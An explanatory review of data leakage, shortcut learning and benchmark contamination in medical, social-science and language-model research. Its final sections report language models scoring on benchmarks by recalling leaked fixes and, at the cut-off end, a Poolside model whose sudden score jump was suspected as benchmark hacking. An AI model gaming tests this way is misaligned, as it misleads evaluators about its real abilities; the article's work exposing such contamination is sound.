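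Matching can also be too strict, because Covid-19 does cause coughs and a classifier can legitimately use them. To test whether a recording would give a doctor more information than a questionnaire in practice, Coppock and colleagues used a test set built to resemble the general population, in which 65% of the infected and 20% of the uninfected had symptoms.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Recording only | 0.733 |
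| Symptoms, age and other personal details | 0.757 |
| Both | 0.787 |

On another team's data, the questionnaire outperformed the recording more clearly, by 0.79 to 0.68. In the table above, adding the recording gave a small but statistically significant improvement, so "no evidence" in the paper's title is slightly too strong. But when the researchers weighed infections prevented against the harm of needless isolation, adding the recording was better in some conditions and worse in others, a much weaker result than the 2020 claims.

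### Beer and refried beans

Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling (2024) started with an implausible claim. They trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of joint disease, to predict which patients avoided beer or refried beans. ZME Science reported accuracies of 73% for beer and 63% for beans, which are hard to judge without knowing what share of patients abstained from each. In the passages that Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quoted from the paper, the researchers ruled out both "mere chance" and the possibility that knees hold hidden information about beer or beans.

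The networks were probably picking up where, when and with what equipment each X-ray was taken. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, had already identified the clinic from the same study's X-rays with over 95% accuracy, and found that patients differed a good deal between clinics. If drinking habits differed too, recognising the clinic would be enough to beat chance. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the networks could also learn to predict the year of the X-ray, and removing one cue did not help much because they then learned another that they had previously ignored.

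Part of the beer result may reflect real anatomy, though. ZME Science also reported that networks could tell a patient's sex from these knee images with 98.7% accuracy, and men and women may drink differently. Strange predictions aren't always artefacts either. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* recounts that networks can predict race from X-rays and sex from retinal photographs. The beer prediction was easy to dismiss because it was absurd. If the same network had predicted equally well who would later need a new knee, the result could easily have been mistaken for a discovery.

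### Sexual orientation from dating photographs

In *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation From Facial Images*, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski (2018) used 35,326 photographs of 14,776 people from an American dating website. An existing face-recognition network turned each face into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical model used these to predict whether the person was looking for men or women. Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a heterosexual man, the model picked out the gay man 81% of the time, and the figure for women was 71%. With five photographs of each person, the figures rose to 91% and 83%. People shown single photographs were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

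Wang and Kosinski argued that the model's accuracy came at least partly from the shape of the face. Face-recognition networks learn to identify a person despite changes in lighting, pose and expression, so the numbers they produce for a face ought to reflect lasting features. In the data, the average gay man's face had a narrower jaw and a larger forehead than the average straight man's, and a model given only the outline of the face still beat chance. Wang and Kosinski linked these differences to a theory that hormones before birth affect both faces and sexual orientation, but accepted that grooming also played a part.

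In response, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell surveyed 8,000 Americans for *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?* (2018). They found that gay and heterosexual people differed on average in their use of make-up and glasses, and that the men also differed in facial hair. Using only the answers to seven yes-or-no questions about things like eyeshadow, hair length and outdoor work, they could identify the lesbian in about 70% of pairs of women, close to the network's 71%. They also pointed out that a camera held low makes a jaw look larger and a forehead smaller, so the outline of a face in a photograph depends partly on the camera angle.

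John Leuner's replication (2019), a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, partly supports both sides. Leuner collected 20,910 new dating photographs and got 68% for men and 77% for women, so the basic effect was not limited to one website. The predictions held steady when the same person changed make-up, glasses, facial hair or head position, which counts against the simplest version of the critics' account. But a model given only heavily blurred faces still scored 63% and 72%. Heavy blurring removes most facial detail but keeps colour and brightness, so much of the signal may come from how people light and edit their pictures.

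Both sides can therefore agree that dating photographs reveal something about sexual orientation, which is enough to support the privacy warning that Wang and Kosinski said was their main purpose. They still disagree about how much of that information comes from facial bone structure. More dating photographs will not resolve the disagreement, because people choose those pictures to attract the kind of partner they want.

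A 2024 study of political orientation used a better design. Kosinski, Poruz Khambatta and Wang photographed 591 people in a laboratory with fixed poses, neutral expressions and no make-up or jewellery. After they removed the effects of age, gender and ethnicity, an algorithm's predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with political views, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation between people. This is some evidence that faces carry weak signals of this sort, but the study concerns another trait and its result is far from the 91% that made headlines.

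### Criminality from identity photographs

The claim in *Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images* (Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, 2016) is much weaker. Wu and Zhang used identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of whom they classed as criminals, and reported that a neural network told the two groups apart with 89.5% accuracy. Always answering "not a criminal" would have scored 61%. They argued that a computer has none of a human judge's prejudices. They also reported that the criminals' upper lips were more curved and that the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was about 20% smaller than the non-criminals'.

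The pictures of criminals came from police departments, and the others came from the web. As in the Covid-19 datasets, this is a fault because every difference between the two sources is also a difference between "criminal" and "non-criminal". In *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (2017), Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov looked at the few examples in Wu and Zhang's paper and thought that the non-criminals were smiling slightly while the criminals were not. A smile widens the mouth, and with it the angle that Wu and Zhang measured. The critics added that the labels depend on whom the police and courts pursue, so a computer trained on them can reproduce human prejudice.

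Wu and Zhang replied that they had cropped out the white collars some critics had noticed, and that their Chinese colleagues saw no smiles, only somewhat more relaxed faces. But a relaxed expression is also a cue unrelated to the structure of the face, so this hardly helps them. They had also run a control with randomly assigned labels, and accuracy fell to about 50%. That shows the network was not merely memorising pictures, but it does nothing to rule out that the network relied on differences between the photo sources, because random labels also break the link between source and label.

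The critics had only a handful of pictures to examine, so they did not prove that the network detected smiles. But whichever cue the network used, its score cannot support a claim about criminal faces, because the photographs of criminals and non-criminals came from different sources. Wu and Zhang would have needed photographs of both groups from the same office, taken under the same rules and before any arrest.

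### Newer and larger medical models

Most of these cases involve older networks. Many hospitals and companies today start from a *foundation model*, a large network trained on a broad collection of images and then adapted to particular tasks. One might expect such a model not to depend on any one hospital, because its training images come from so many.

One old shortcut involves the drain that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. A network can learn to find patients who already have a drain and miss the untreated ones who need it. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier network had an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. The paper examined MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays together with medical text. With a simple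 classifier on top, MedCLIP had an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

The smaller gap does not show that the model ignores drains. Pedersen and colleagues sorted both healthy and sick patients by whether they had a drain, and when every picture in a group shows a drain, the drain cannot help the model tell the sick from the healthy. Their drain labels were also unreliable, since three of the five pictures they inspected showed a drain but were labelled as having none. They do report signs of a shortcut, mainly that the model's confidence rose in its later layers, where an earlier study had found the effect of small artificial marks. This evidence is weak, because a collapsed lung is also a local feature and could have the same effect.

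The evidence from microscope slides of tissue is better. Laboratories stain and scan slides differently, so each medical centre's slides have a recognisable look. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a test for prostate-cancer models, summarises two studies of foundation models for such slides. De Jong and colleagues could predict the medical centre from the output of nine out of ten models with 93–99% accuracy. Kömen and colleagues tested 20 models and found none that was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to do better, but even correcting both the stains and the models' output did not remove the drop in performance between centres.

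*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) rightly warns that a model can contain information about the hospital without that information affecting its predictions. De Jong and colleagues partly addressed this in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) by examining the slides for which classifiers built on pathology foundation models named the wrong type of cancer. They traced these mistakes to slides of other cancers from the same hospital, so the look of a hospital's slides did pull predictions towards the wrong answer.

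Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, trained six models to sort 7,216 public brain scans into three kinds of tumour and "no tumour". Of the 400 tumour-free test images, 391 came from a single source, so the source was again a strong cue. All six models scored between 94.5% and 95.6% on the usual test, partly because it contained near-copies of training images. On 1,675 images from another collection, they scored between 77.6% and 95.0%. MedSigLIP, a foundation model trained on medical images, scored lowest, and an older general vision network scored highest. Other differences between the collections may account for some of that spread, but nobody could have predicted it from the usual test, where the six models' scores were statistically indistinguishable.

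## How do test answers leak into a scientific model, and how much does it matter?

Asare's usual test contained near-copies of training images, which is one form of leakage. Leakage can happen with any kind of data, often during routine steps before training, such as filling gaps in a spreadsheet or choosing which columns to keep. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects cases from 17 fields and sorts them into eight types.

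| What goes wrong | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test data affect training | No test set | The nursery scores its model on the same leaves it used for training |
| | Joint pre-processing | Staff fill gaps in the records with averages from all the leaves, including the test leaves |
| | Joint choice of features | A laboratory picks the 20 genes that best separate all its sick and healthy patients, and only then splits the patients |
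| | Duplicates | The same photograph is in both sets |
| A feature gives the answer away | Illegitimate feature | A study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether people took drugs for it |
| The test does not match the claim | Wrong order in time | A model trained on data from 2015 "predicts" events of 2010 |
| | Dependent cases | A study of tissue slides claimed to work for new patients but tested on patients from its training set |
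| | Biased test sample | An autism study left out borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose |

Whether something is a leak depends on what the model is claimed to do. Testing on new slides from patients in the training data is fine if doctors will use the model only on those patients. Similarly, the tribunal summaries that Watson and colleagues studied can fairly be used to classify old judgments, but not to forecast new ones.

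Kapoor and Narayanan count a biased test sample as a type of leakage. They accept that earlier writers did not use the word this way, but include the type because it also inflates scores through spurious correlations. They therefore classify the pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues studied as a case of leakage. "Confounding" describes that fault better, since the problem was the link between hospital and diagnosis.

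### Four papers on civil war

Political scientists try to predict civil wars from facts about a country such as its income, its poverty rate and whether it is a democracy. They have traditionally used *logistic regression*, which works like the nursery model that had one weight for watermarks and one for spots. From 2016, several papers reported that more complex models did far better. One is the *random forest*, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. Another, AdaBoost, builds its trees one after another and gives more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong.

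Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers published between January 2016 and May 2021 and found 124. Of these, 12 predicted civil war, used a separate test set and shared all their code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed the code and found errors in four: Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), Wang (2019), and Kaufman and colleagues (2019). These four were the only ones of the 12 that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, and all had appeared in leading journals. The figures below come from the appendix to Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. They are AUCs, except for Kaufman and colleagues, who reported accuracy.

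| Paper | Leak | Best complex model: reported, corrected | Best logistic regression: reported, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | Filled gaps in training and test data together | 0.94, 0.64 | 0.90, 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | Reused a dataset with gaps filled that way | 0.91, 0.75 | 0.77, 0.79 |
| Wang | Reused the same dataset | 0.94, 0.82 | 0.80, 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Included features that record the outcome | 99.0%, 97.4% | 98.7%, 97.2% |

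The leak in the 2016 paper worked like this:

1. Over 95% of the values in the test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 features were blank in every row.
2. Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps with a program that estimates each missing value from the other columns. One of those columns was the outcome, war or peace.
3. Peaceful test cases therefore got values typical of peace in the training data, while cases of war got different ones.
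4. The random forest could then work out the outcome from the invented values.

The share of agricultural exports in a country's economy was one of the forest's most important features. In the original data, its values for war and peace overlapped heavily, but the values that the program filled in for the training data did not overlap. A forest can learn that a narrow range of values means peace, while logistic regression has only one weight per feature and can learn only that war becomes more likely or less likely as the share rises. The leak therefore helped the forest more, though it also inflated the scores of the logistic regressions.

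Kapoor and Narayanan checked this explanation with a simulation. They created 2,000 cases with one feature weakly related to the outcome, deleted some of that feature's values and filled the gaps in the same way. The forest's accuracy rose as they deleted more values, although deleting data can only make the real task harder.

Two groups had already criticised the 2016 paper in print, and its authors had revised their code in response, but the leak remained. One of those critiques, Wang's paper, also used the leaky dataset.

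Kaufman and colleagues instead used features that revealed the answer, including the number of civil wars in progress and the aims of the rebels, a column that was blank unless a war had started. They also compared their models with a rule that always predicts peace, which is 86.1% accurate. But they were predicting whether a war was under way, and wars tend to last for years. A rule that repeats last year's outcome is therefore 97.5% accurate, and none of the corrected models beat it.

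The corrected figures are only rough estimates of how well complex models can predict wars. The test set in the 2016 paper was missing most of its values, so Kapoor and Narayanan had to fill them in by another method to correct the paper, and they do not defend using such a dataset at all. The test set also contained only 19 wars, so the difference between 0.64 and 0.68 could easily be due to chance. They point out on the project's Princeton University website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, that a claim may still be true when the evidence for it fails. Narayanan adds that several of his own results have failed in this way.

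Three of the four papers also relied on data filled in by the same team, so there were closer to two independent mistakes than four. The pattern is still significant, because the errors turned up only in the papers with the striking claim. They were visible only in the code and data, not in the articles.

### Why the best of several tries looks too good

Test answers can also leak through the researcher's choices. Suppose someone trains ten models, scores them all on the test set and reports the best. None of the models trained on test data, but the researcher used the test answers to choose which one to report.

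Test scores are partly luck, but nine of the 12 civil-war papers reported no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One of them, by Blair and Sambanis (2020), had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test set. Its best model had an AUC of 0.85, but Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95.

The size of the effect is easy to work out. Take a model that guesses at random between two equally common answers, so that its true accuracy is 50%, and test it on 200 cases. The standard error, which measures how far the score typically strays from the truth, is

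√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

If ten such models guess independently, their scores roughly follow a bell curve, and the highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The best model will therefore score 55.4% on average, which is 1.54 × 3.5 = 5.4 points too high. A single guesser gets 110 or more of the 200 cases right about 9% of the time, so the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or 61%.

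| Independent tries | Expected excess, 200 test cases | Expected excess, 5,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 1.8 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of tries and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of test cases. A large test set therefore protects well against it, but even a handful of tries can produce a large excess when the test set is small.

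Real models are rarely independent, because they learn from the same data and tend to fail on the same cases. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it from 5.4 points to 2.7. Real models also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. The usual remedy is to choose the winner on a third dataset, often called a validation set, and use the test set once, at the end.

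### Measurements on 2,047 datasets

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effects of many kinds of leak on the same 2,047 datasets. Each dataset was a table with one case per row and one feature per column, and the task was always to predict which of two outcomes each case had. Half of the tables had fewer than about 1,900 rows.

For each table, Roth ran a clean procedure and a leaky one that differed in a single step. Both used *cross-validation*, which splits the rows into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. Both procedures used the same split, so any consistent difference in AUC comes from the leaky step.

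| Leaky step | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling the features using all the data | 0.000 |
| Using test scores to decide when to stop training | +0.008 |
| Replacing each category with its average outcome in all the data | +0.021 |
| Picking the best of ten models by test score | +0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | +0.045 |

Scaling makes features comparable, usually by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its spread. Textbooks warn against calculating these values from the whole table, including the test rows, but Roth found that none of nine leaks of this general type raised AUC by as much as 0.005. A chain of three lowered it by 0.007. This makes sense because the test rows hardly change an average taken over 1,900 rows, and the average does not depend on the outcomes.

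Roth found that picking the model with the best test score, rather than one at random, raised AUC on 92% of the tables. Part of this gain was real because some models were better than others. Roth estimated that luck accounted for about 90% of the gain on tables of 2,000 rows but only about 10% on tables of 10,000. The estimate assumes that models trained with different seeds differ only by luck.

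A *seed* is the number that sets a program's random choices, so changing it should not make a model systematically better. The figure of 0.045 for seeds is less certain than it looks, because in another of Roth's experiments the best of ten seeds added 0.016 for random forests and nothing for logistic regression, which gives the same model every time. The effect also shrinks as the dataset grows, as expected from the arithmetic above. In one experiment, it fell from 0.137 at 50 rows to 0.005 at 10,000.

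Duplicates most inflated the scores of models that memorise their training data. Roth copied some of the test rows into the training data and compared six types of model. Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats features as unrelated, gained least. A single decision tree that could grow without limit gained most when Roth copied 10% or 30% of the rows, because such a tree can fit every training row exactly. Its AUC rose by 0.011 more than logistic regression's with 5% of the rows copied, and by 0.064 more with 30%.

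Roth concludes that teachers stress the wrong leak. This seems right for scaling, but not for all pre-processing. In the 2016 civil-war paper, filling in missing values raised a random forest's AUC from 0.64 to 0.94. The program that filled them in used the outcomes, which scaling ignores. Roth's results fit this distinction, since replacing categories with their average outcome, which also uses the test answers, added 0.021.

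Another risky step is *oversampling*, which adds extra examples of a rare outcome so that a model does not neglect it. A popular version, SMOTE, creates new cases by blending pairs of similar rare ones. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, tested it on data from 7,043 telephone customers, some of whom had cancelled their contracts. Running SMOTE before splitting the data into training and test sets raised the F1 for cancellations by 13.1 points out of 100, averaged over ten types of model. About 36% of the invented training cases lay between a test customer and a close neighbour. When Roy kept the same faulty order but gave the rare cases more weight instead of inventing new ones, the scores did not rise this way.

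Roth's ranking may not hold for data other than tidy tables. The main experiments did not cover images, text or neural networks, and Roth planted the leaks deliberately, so leaks in real projects may be larger or smaller. Most of the tables had no time order, but on 14 that did, mixing past and future rows added 0.023 on average. Choosing features on all the data added almost nothing on ordinary tables. On tables with many features relative to their number of rows, as is often the case with genetic data, it added 0.018, and up to 0.10 in the worst cases. Roth has published the experiment scripts but not yet the raw results, and also develops software intended to prevent leakage.

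### Microbes in tumours

The most prominent recent case combined a pre-processing leak with a separate measurement error. Poore, Kopylova and colleagues searched DNA and RNA data from 33 types of cancer for traces of microbes. Their 2020 *Nature* paper, *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, reported that most major types had their own microbial signature, in the blood as well as in the tumour. Most of their classifiers were between 95% and 100% accurate, which raised hopes of a blood test for many cancers. By 2024 the study had 610 citations and had helped to launch a company, Micronoma.

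Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, grew suspicious because some of the most useful microbes were implausible, such as species known only from plants, the sea or extreme environments. They found two errors.

The first error was in the counts of microbial DNA. Poore's team removed the DNA fragments that a standard program had recognised as human and compared the rest with a database of microbes, but the program had missed millions of human fragments. Many draft bacterial genomes in the database contain stretches of human DNA by mistake, and the database did not include the human genome, so the matching program counted human fragments as bacterial. In 156 bladder-cancer samples, Poore's team counted an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* fragments per sample. Gihawi and colleagues counted an average of 36 using a cleaner database.

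The second error was the leak. Laboratories handle samples differently, which can mislead a classifier just as the differences between Zech's hospitals did. To remove such differences, Poore's team *normalised* the counts (adjusted them statistically to make samples comparable), but this added information about each sample's cancer type to the data.

The data on *Hepandensovirus* are a clear example of such a leak. In *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (Retraction Watch, 2024), Steven Salzberg, one of the critics, said that the virus infects shrimp and does not exist in humans. In the raw data, one sample had two fragments of the virus and the other 17,624 had none. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples from a rare cancer of the adrenal gland had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 samples of any other kind had a value that low. A classifier could therefore identify the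 cancer quite well from the normalised values, even though the raw data contained almost no trace of the virus.

To find out how far this went, Gihawi and colleagues made a test that no honest classifier could pass:

1. They selected samples and groups of microbes for which every raw count was zero. Such a table contains no information about cancer.
2. They replaced each zero with the value it had received in normalisation.
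3. They kept the 12,803 samples from primary tumours and 66 groups of microbes.
4. They ran Poore's own code on this table to pick out each of 32 cancers from the rest.

The classifiers typically caught 94% of the tumours they were looking for and correctly rejected 90% of the others. For 14 of the 32 cancers, their AUC was at least as high as the original classifiers'. Because the microbes were absent, the information these classifiers used must have come from the normalisation.

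Gihawi and colleagues could not tell exactly where the procedure went wrong. They suspect its supervised step, which uses facts about the samples to decide which differences to keep. *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, a 2026 review, likewise attributes the high accuracy to information about tumour type that entered the data during normalisation.

Poore's team defended the finding in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They reanalysed the data with updated methods and argued that signatures specific to each cancer were still there. This is a fair reply, since tumours could contain distinctive microbes even if the normalisation was faulty. But it defends the existence of signatures, not the near-perfect classifiers that had made the 2020 paper famous.

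*Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors. According to the retraction notice, which Retraction Watch reprinted, expert reviewers examined the criticisms and the reply and confirmed that some findings were affected and that the conclusions based on them no longer had support. The senior author, Rob Knight, accepted the retraction but maintained that the major conclusions were true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review.

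Gihawi and colleagues listed more than a dozen later studies that had already used the data. One was a 2022 paper on predicting patients' survival and response to drugs. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin reanalysed their data with an updated method, could not reproduce their results and withdrew the paper, as they explain in their *Retraction Note*.

The near-perfect scores were artefacts, but a weaker effect may be real. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* (2026) compared the microbes that Sepich-Poore's team and Ge's team had each found in 24 types of cancer. For 19 or 20 of the 24, depending on the direction of the comparison, one team's profile of a cancer was closer to the other team's profile of the same cancer than to its profiles of other cancers. The paper concludes that the signatures are biological rather than products of the data processing.

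That goes too far, because both teams analysed data from the same collection of samples. If bacteria contaminated the samples at one hospital, both teams would find them and could mistake them for a signature of whichever cancer that hospital mostly supplied. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, another review from 2026, calls the matter unresolved for samples with so little microbial DNA. To settle it, researchers would need new samples of each cancer from several hospitals, processed alongside empty tubes that show what the laboratory adds.

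## When does a language model score well because it has seen the answers?

Language models learn to predict text by training on a large part of the public web, where researchers also publish their *benchmarks*, the standard question sets on which they compare models. Test answers can therefore reach a model in three ways. The training data may contain the test questions word for word, the data may contain reworded or translated versions, or the model may find the answers during the test, for instance on a website it can open. The first two are called *contamination*. Each route needs its own check, because a search for copied text will not find a reworded question, and clean training data do not stop a model from looking up answers.

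### Copied questions

When developers publish their training data, anyone can search it for test questions, usually by looking for shared runs of words. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a leak in its own experiments, where 175 of 450 logic questions shared a run of 13 words with the training data because both came from the same pool of puzzles. The original script had checked the other sources but skipped this pool, on the assumption that it was only for testing. Removing the overlapping questions changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points depending on the version of the model, so the leak had also distorted the comparison between versions.

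Most leading developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to test the model instead. The simplest test is to give it the first half of a benchmark question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. A match suggests memory, but the model can sometimes infer the rest from the first half, because some questions have only one natural ending. A variant hides one part of a question, such as an answer option, and has the model guess it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed the hidden part correctly far less often on newly generated problems than on established benchmarks. Some new problems still seemed to follow patterns that made the hidden part predictable. A correct guess therefore does not prove that the model has seen the question,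 and the rate on established benchmarks has to be compared with the rate on new problems.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a stricter check, in which the input contains no part of the target question. It works on *base models*, which have had only their first, general training on text. After answering a question, a base model tends to keep writing, usually making up more questions in the same style. The researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and one test question, let them keep writing, and compared the output with the rest of the test. They counted a leak only if the model reproduced another question in full, with its options or context and the official answer.

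Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a problem from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and then wrote out the next four problems in order, with their official solutions. It also reproduced the original's misspelling "examble". The table lists leak rates for HumanEval, OpenBookQA (science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics), followed by the average score on 20 benchmarks before and after the researchers marked every leaked question wrong.

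| Base model | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | Average score | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last, while DeepSeek and Hy3 lose 1.5 and 1.3 points. The last column understates ability, because a model may have memorised a problem that it could also have solved. The leak rates are probably too low. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval, with more tests and its own official solutions, yet ERNIE's leak rate on it was only 6.1%. Strict matching missed the other leaks because ERNIE wrote out HumanEval's solutions instead. Strict matching can also count leaks that didn't happen. All four models appeared to leak between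 12% and 15% of WinoGrande, but its sentences come in near-identical pairs, so a model given one sentence can produce the other without having seen it.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

The finished models that companies sell are harder to test this way, because their later training teaches them to stop after the answer. OpenAI had to find another method when it began to doubt SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that it published in August 2024 and that became a standard measure of new models. Each problem comes from a bug that developers reported and fixed in a public software project. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its own fix passes hidden tests.

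In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the hidden tests were unfair. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and the other 5.1% had assorted faults.

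OpenAI had picked problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If no model could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the top model was either solving nearly all of the other problems or passing some of those 82.

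GPT-5.2 passed some unfair tests, solving 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the description did not explicitly call for. According to GPT-5.2's written reasoning, the parameter had probably been added around version 4.1 of the software, and hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The model could have learned this from public release notes without having seen the benchmark, but it is still leakage because those notes describe the solution.

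That was OpenAI's second reason. To see how widespread this was, the company had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, for up to 15 rounds each. GPT-5 had the answers, so a separate model checked the strongest cases to make sure it had not given too much away. All three models recalled fixes or descriptions for some problems. Opus 4.5 named the file and function that one fix had changed and quoted a programmer's comment from it word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem and its fix when given only the reference number. The published example for GPT-5.2 is weaker evidence because the hint had already described most of the fix.

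OpenAI gave examples but no count, so nobody can work out how much of the 80.9% score came from memory. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the same probing found fewer and milder cases. OpenAI has since estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too.

### Reworded questions

GPQA is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions written by experts. In July 2026 the developers of Soofi S, an open model for German and English, disclosed that they had mistakenly trained it on reworded GPQA questions. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) explains that they had meant to include reworded training questions from 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training questions, but the website that hosts it labels its only file "train" by default, and the developers' program selected files by label. As a result, the reworded test questions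 went into the training data in both English and machine-translated German.

People outside the project noticed the questions in the published data shortly after the model's release. The developers had seen no sign of the leak in their own monitoring. During the last phase of training, the score on GPQA's Diamond subset rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, with no jump when the reworded questions entered the training data. The HumanEval score rose by 18.3 points over the same phase. Nobody knows how much of the 11-point rise on GPQA came from the leak, and the developers withdrew the scores. They also found that three other benchmarks had leaked through the same error, though they had never reported results on them.

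One of their remedies is to screen future training data for runs of words that also occur in the tests. This would probably have missed the reworded questions, since such checks are known to miss paraphrases, as *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* also warns. Their other remedy, an approved list of training files, would have prevented the accident. Outsiders could find the mistake only because the developers had published the data, so a company that keeps its training data secret could make the same error and never learn of it.

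Training data can come to resemble a test even without an accident. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examined the public training data of the model Olmo 3 and found material that works like samples from major reasoning benchmarks. Training on such material can raise the score on one benchmark without making the model better at reasoning in general. The boundary between practice and contamination is unclear. A student who works through past exams learns something, but the exam result is then weaker evidence of how the student would handle an unfamiliar problem.

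### New questions

The obvious remedy for both kinds of contamination is to use questions newer than the model. Researchers compare the model's scores on questions from before and after its *training cutoff*, the date when its training data end. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) does this with illustrated questions, in English and Hindi, from JEE Advanced, an Indian entrance exam for engineering students. Exam papers from 2019 to 2024 might have been in the training data of the models tested. The 2025 exam paper dates from 18 May, and its answers came out on 2 June.

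The strongest models kept most of their scores on the 2025 paper. GPT-5 did 5.3% worse, OpenAI's o3 4.7% worse and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.3% worse, while models with public weights did between 0.2% and 1.9% better. The strong models still led the others by 28 to 37 points. If that lead had come mainly from memorised past papers, it should have shrunk sharply on a paper the models had not seen.

The small drops are hard to interpret. The 2025 set had 190 questions, so a model with a true accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 2.9 points, and a drop of 5 points could be chance. Some memorisation of old papers would also explain it. A harder 2025 paper would explain it less well, because the other models' scores did not fall. Some models may also have seen the 2025 questions before. The researchers found that models released after 2 June had no advantage over earlier ones, but a model's training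 data usually end months before its release, which weakens this check.

Instead of waiting for a new exam, researchers can write a variant of an existing test. MaxxBench (Lo and Lo, 2026) changes the requirements or starting code of 89 existing programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested models on both versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the changed ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% and 62.5%. The models may have memorised the originals or trained heavily on similar tasks, but the changed tasks may also be harder. Testing programmers who had seen neither version could show whether they are.

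### Answers within reach

Fresh questions do not help if the test itself contains the answers. In May 2026, staff at the AI company Poolside found on a Monday that a model in training had gained about 20 points on SWE-Bench Pro over the weekend. Its score of about 64% would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) write in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that they were suspicious at once because no other benchmark showed a similar rise.

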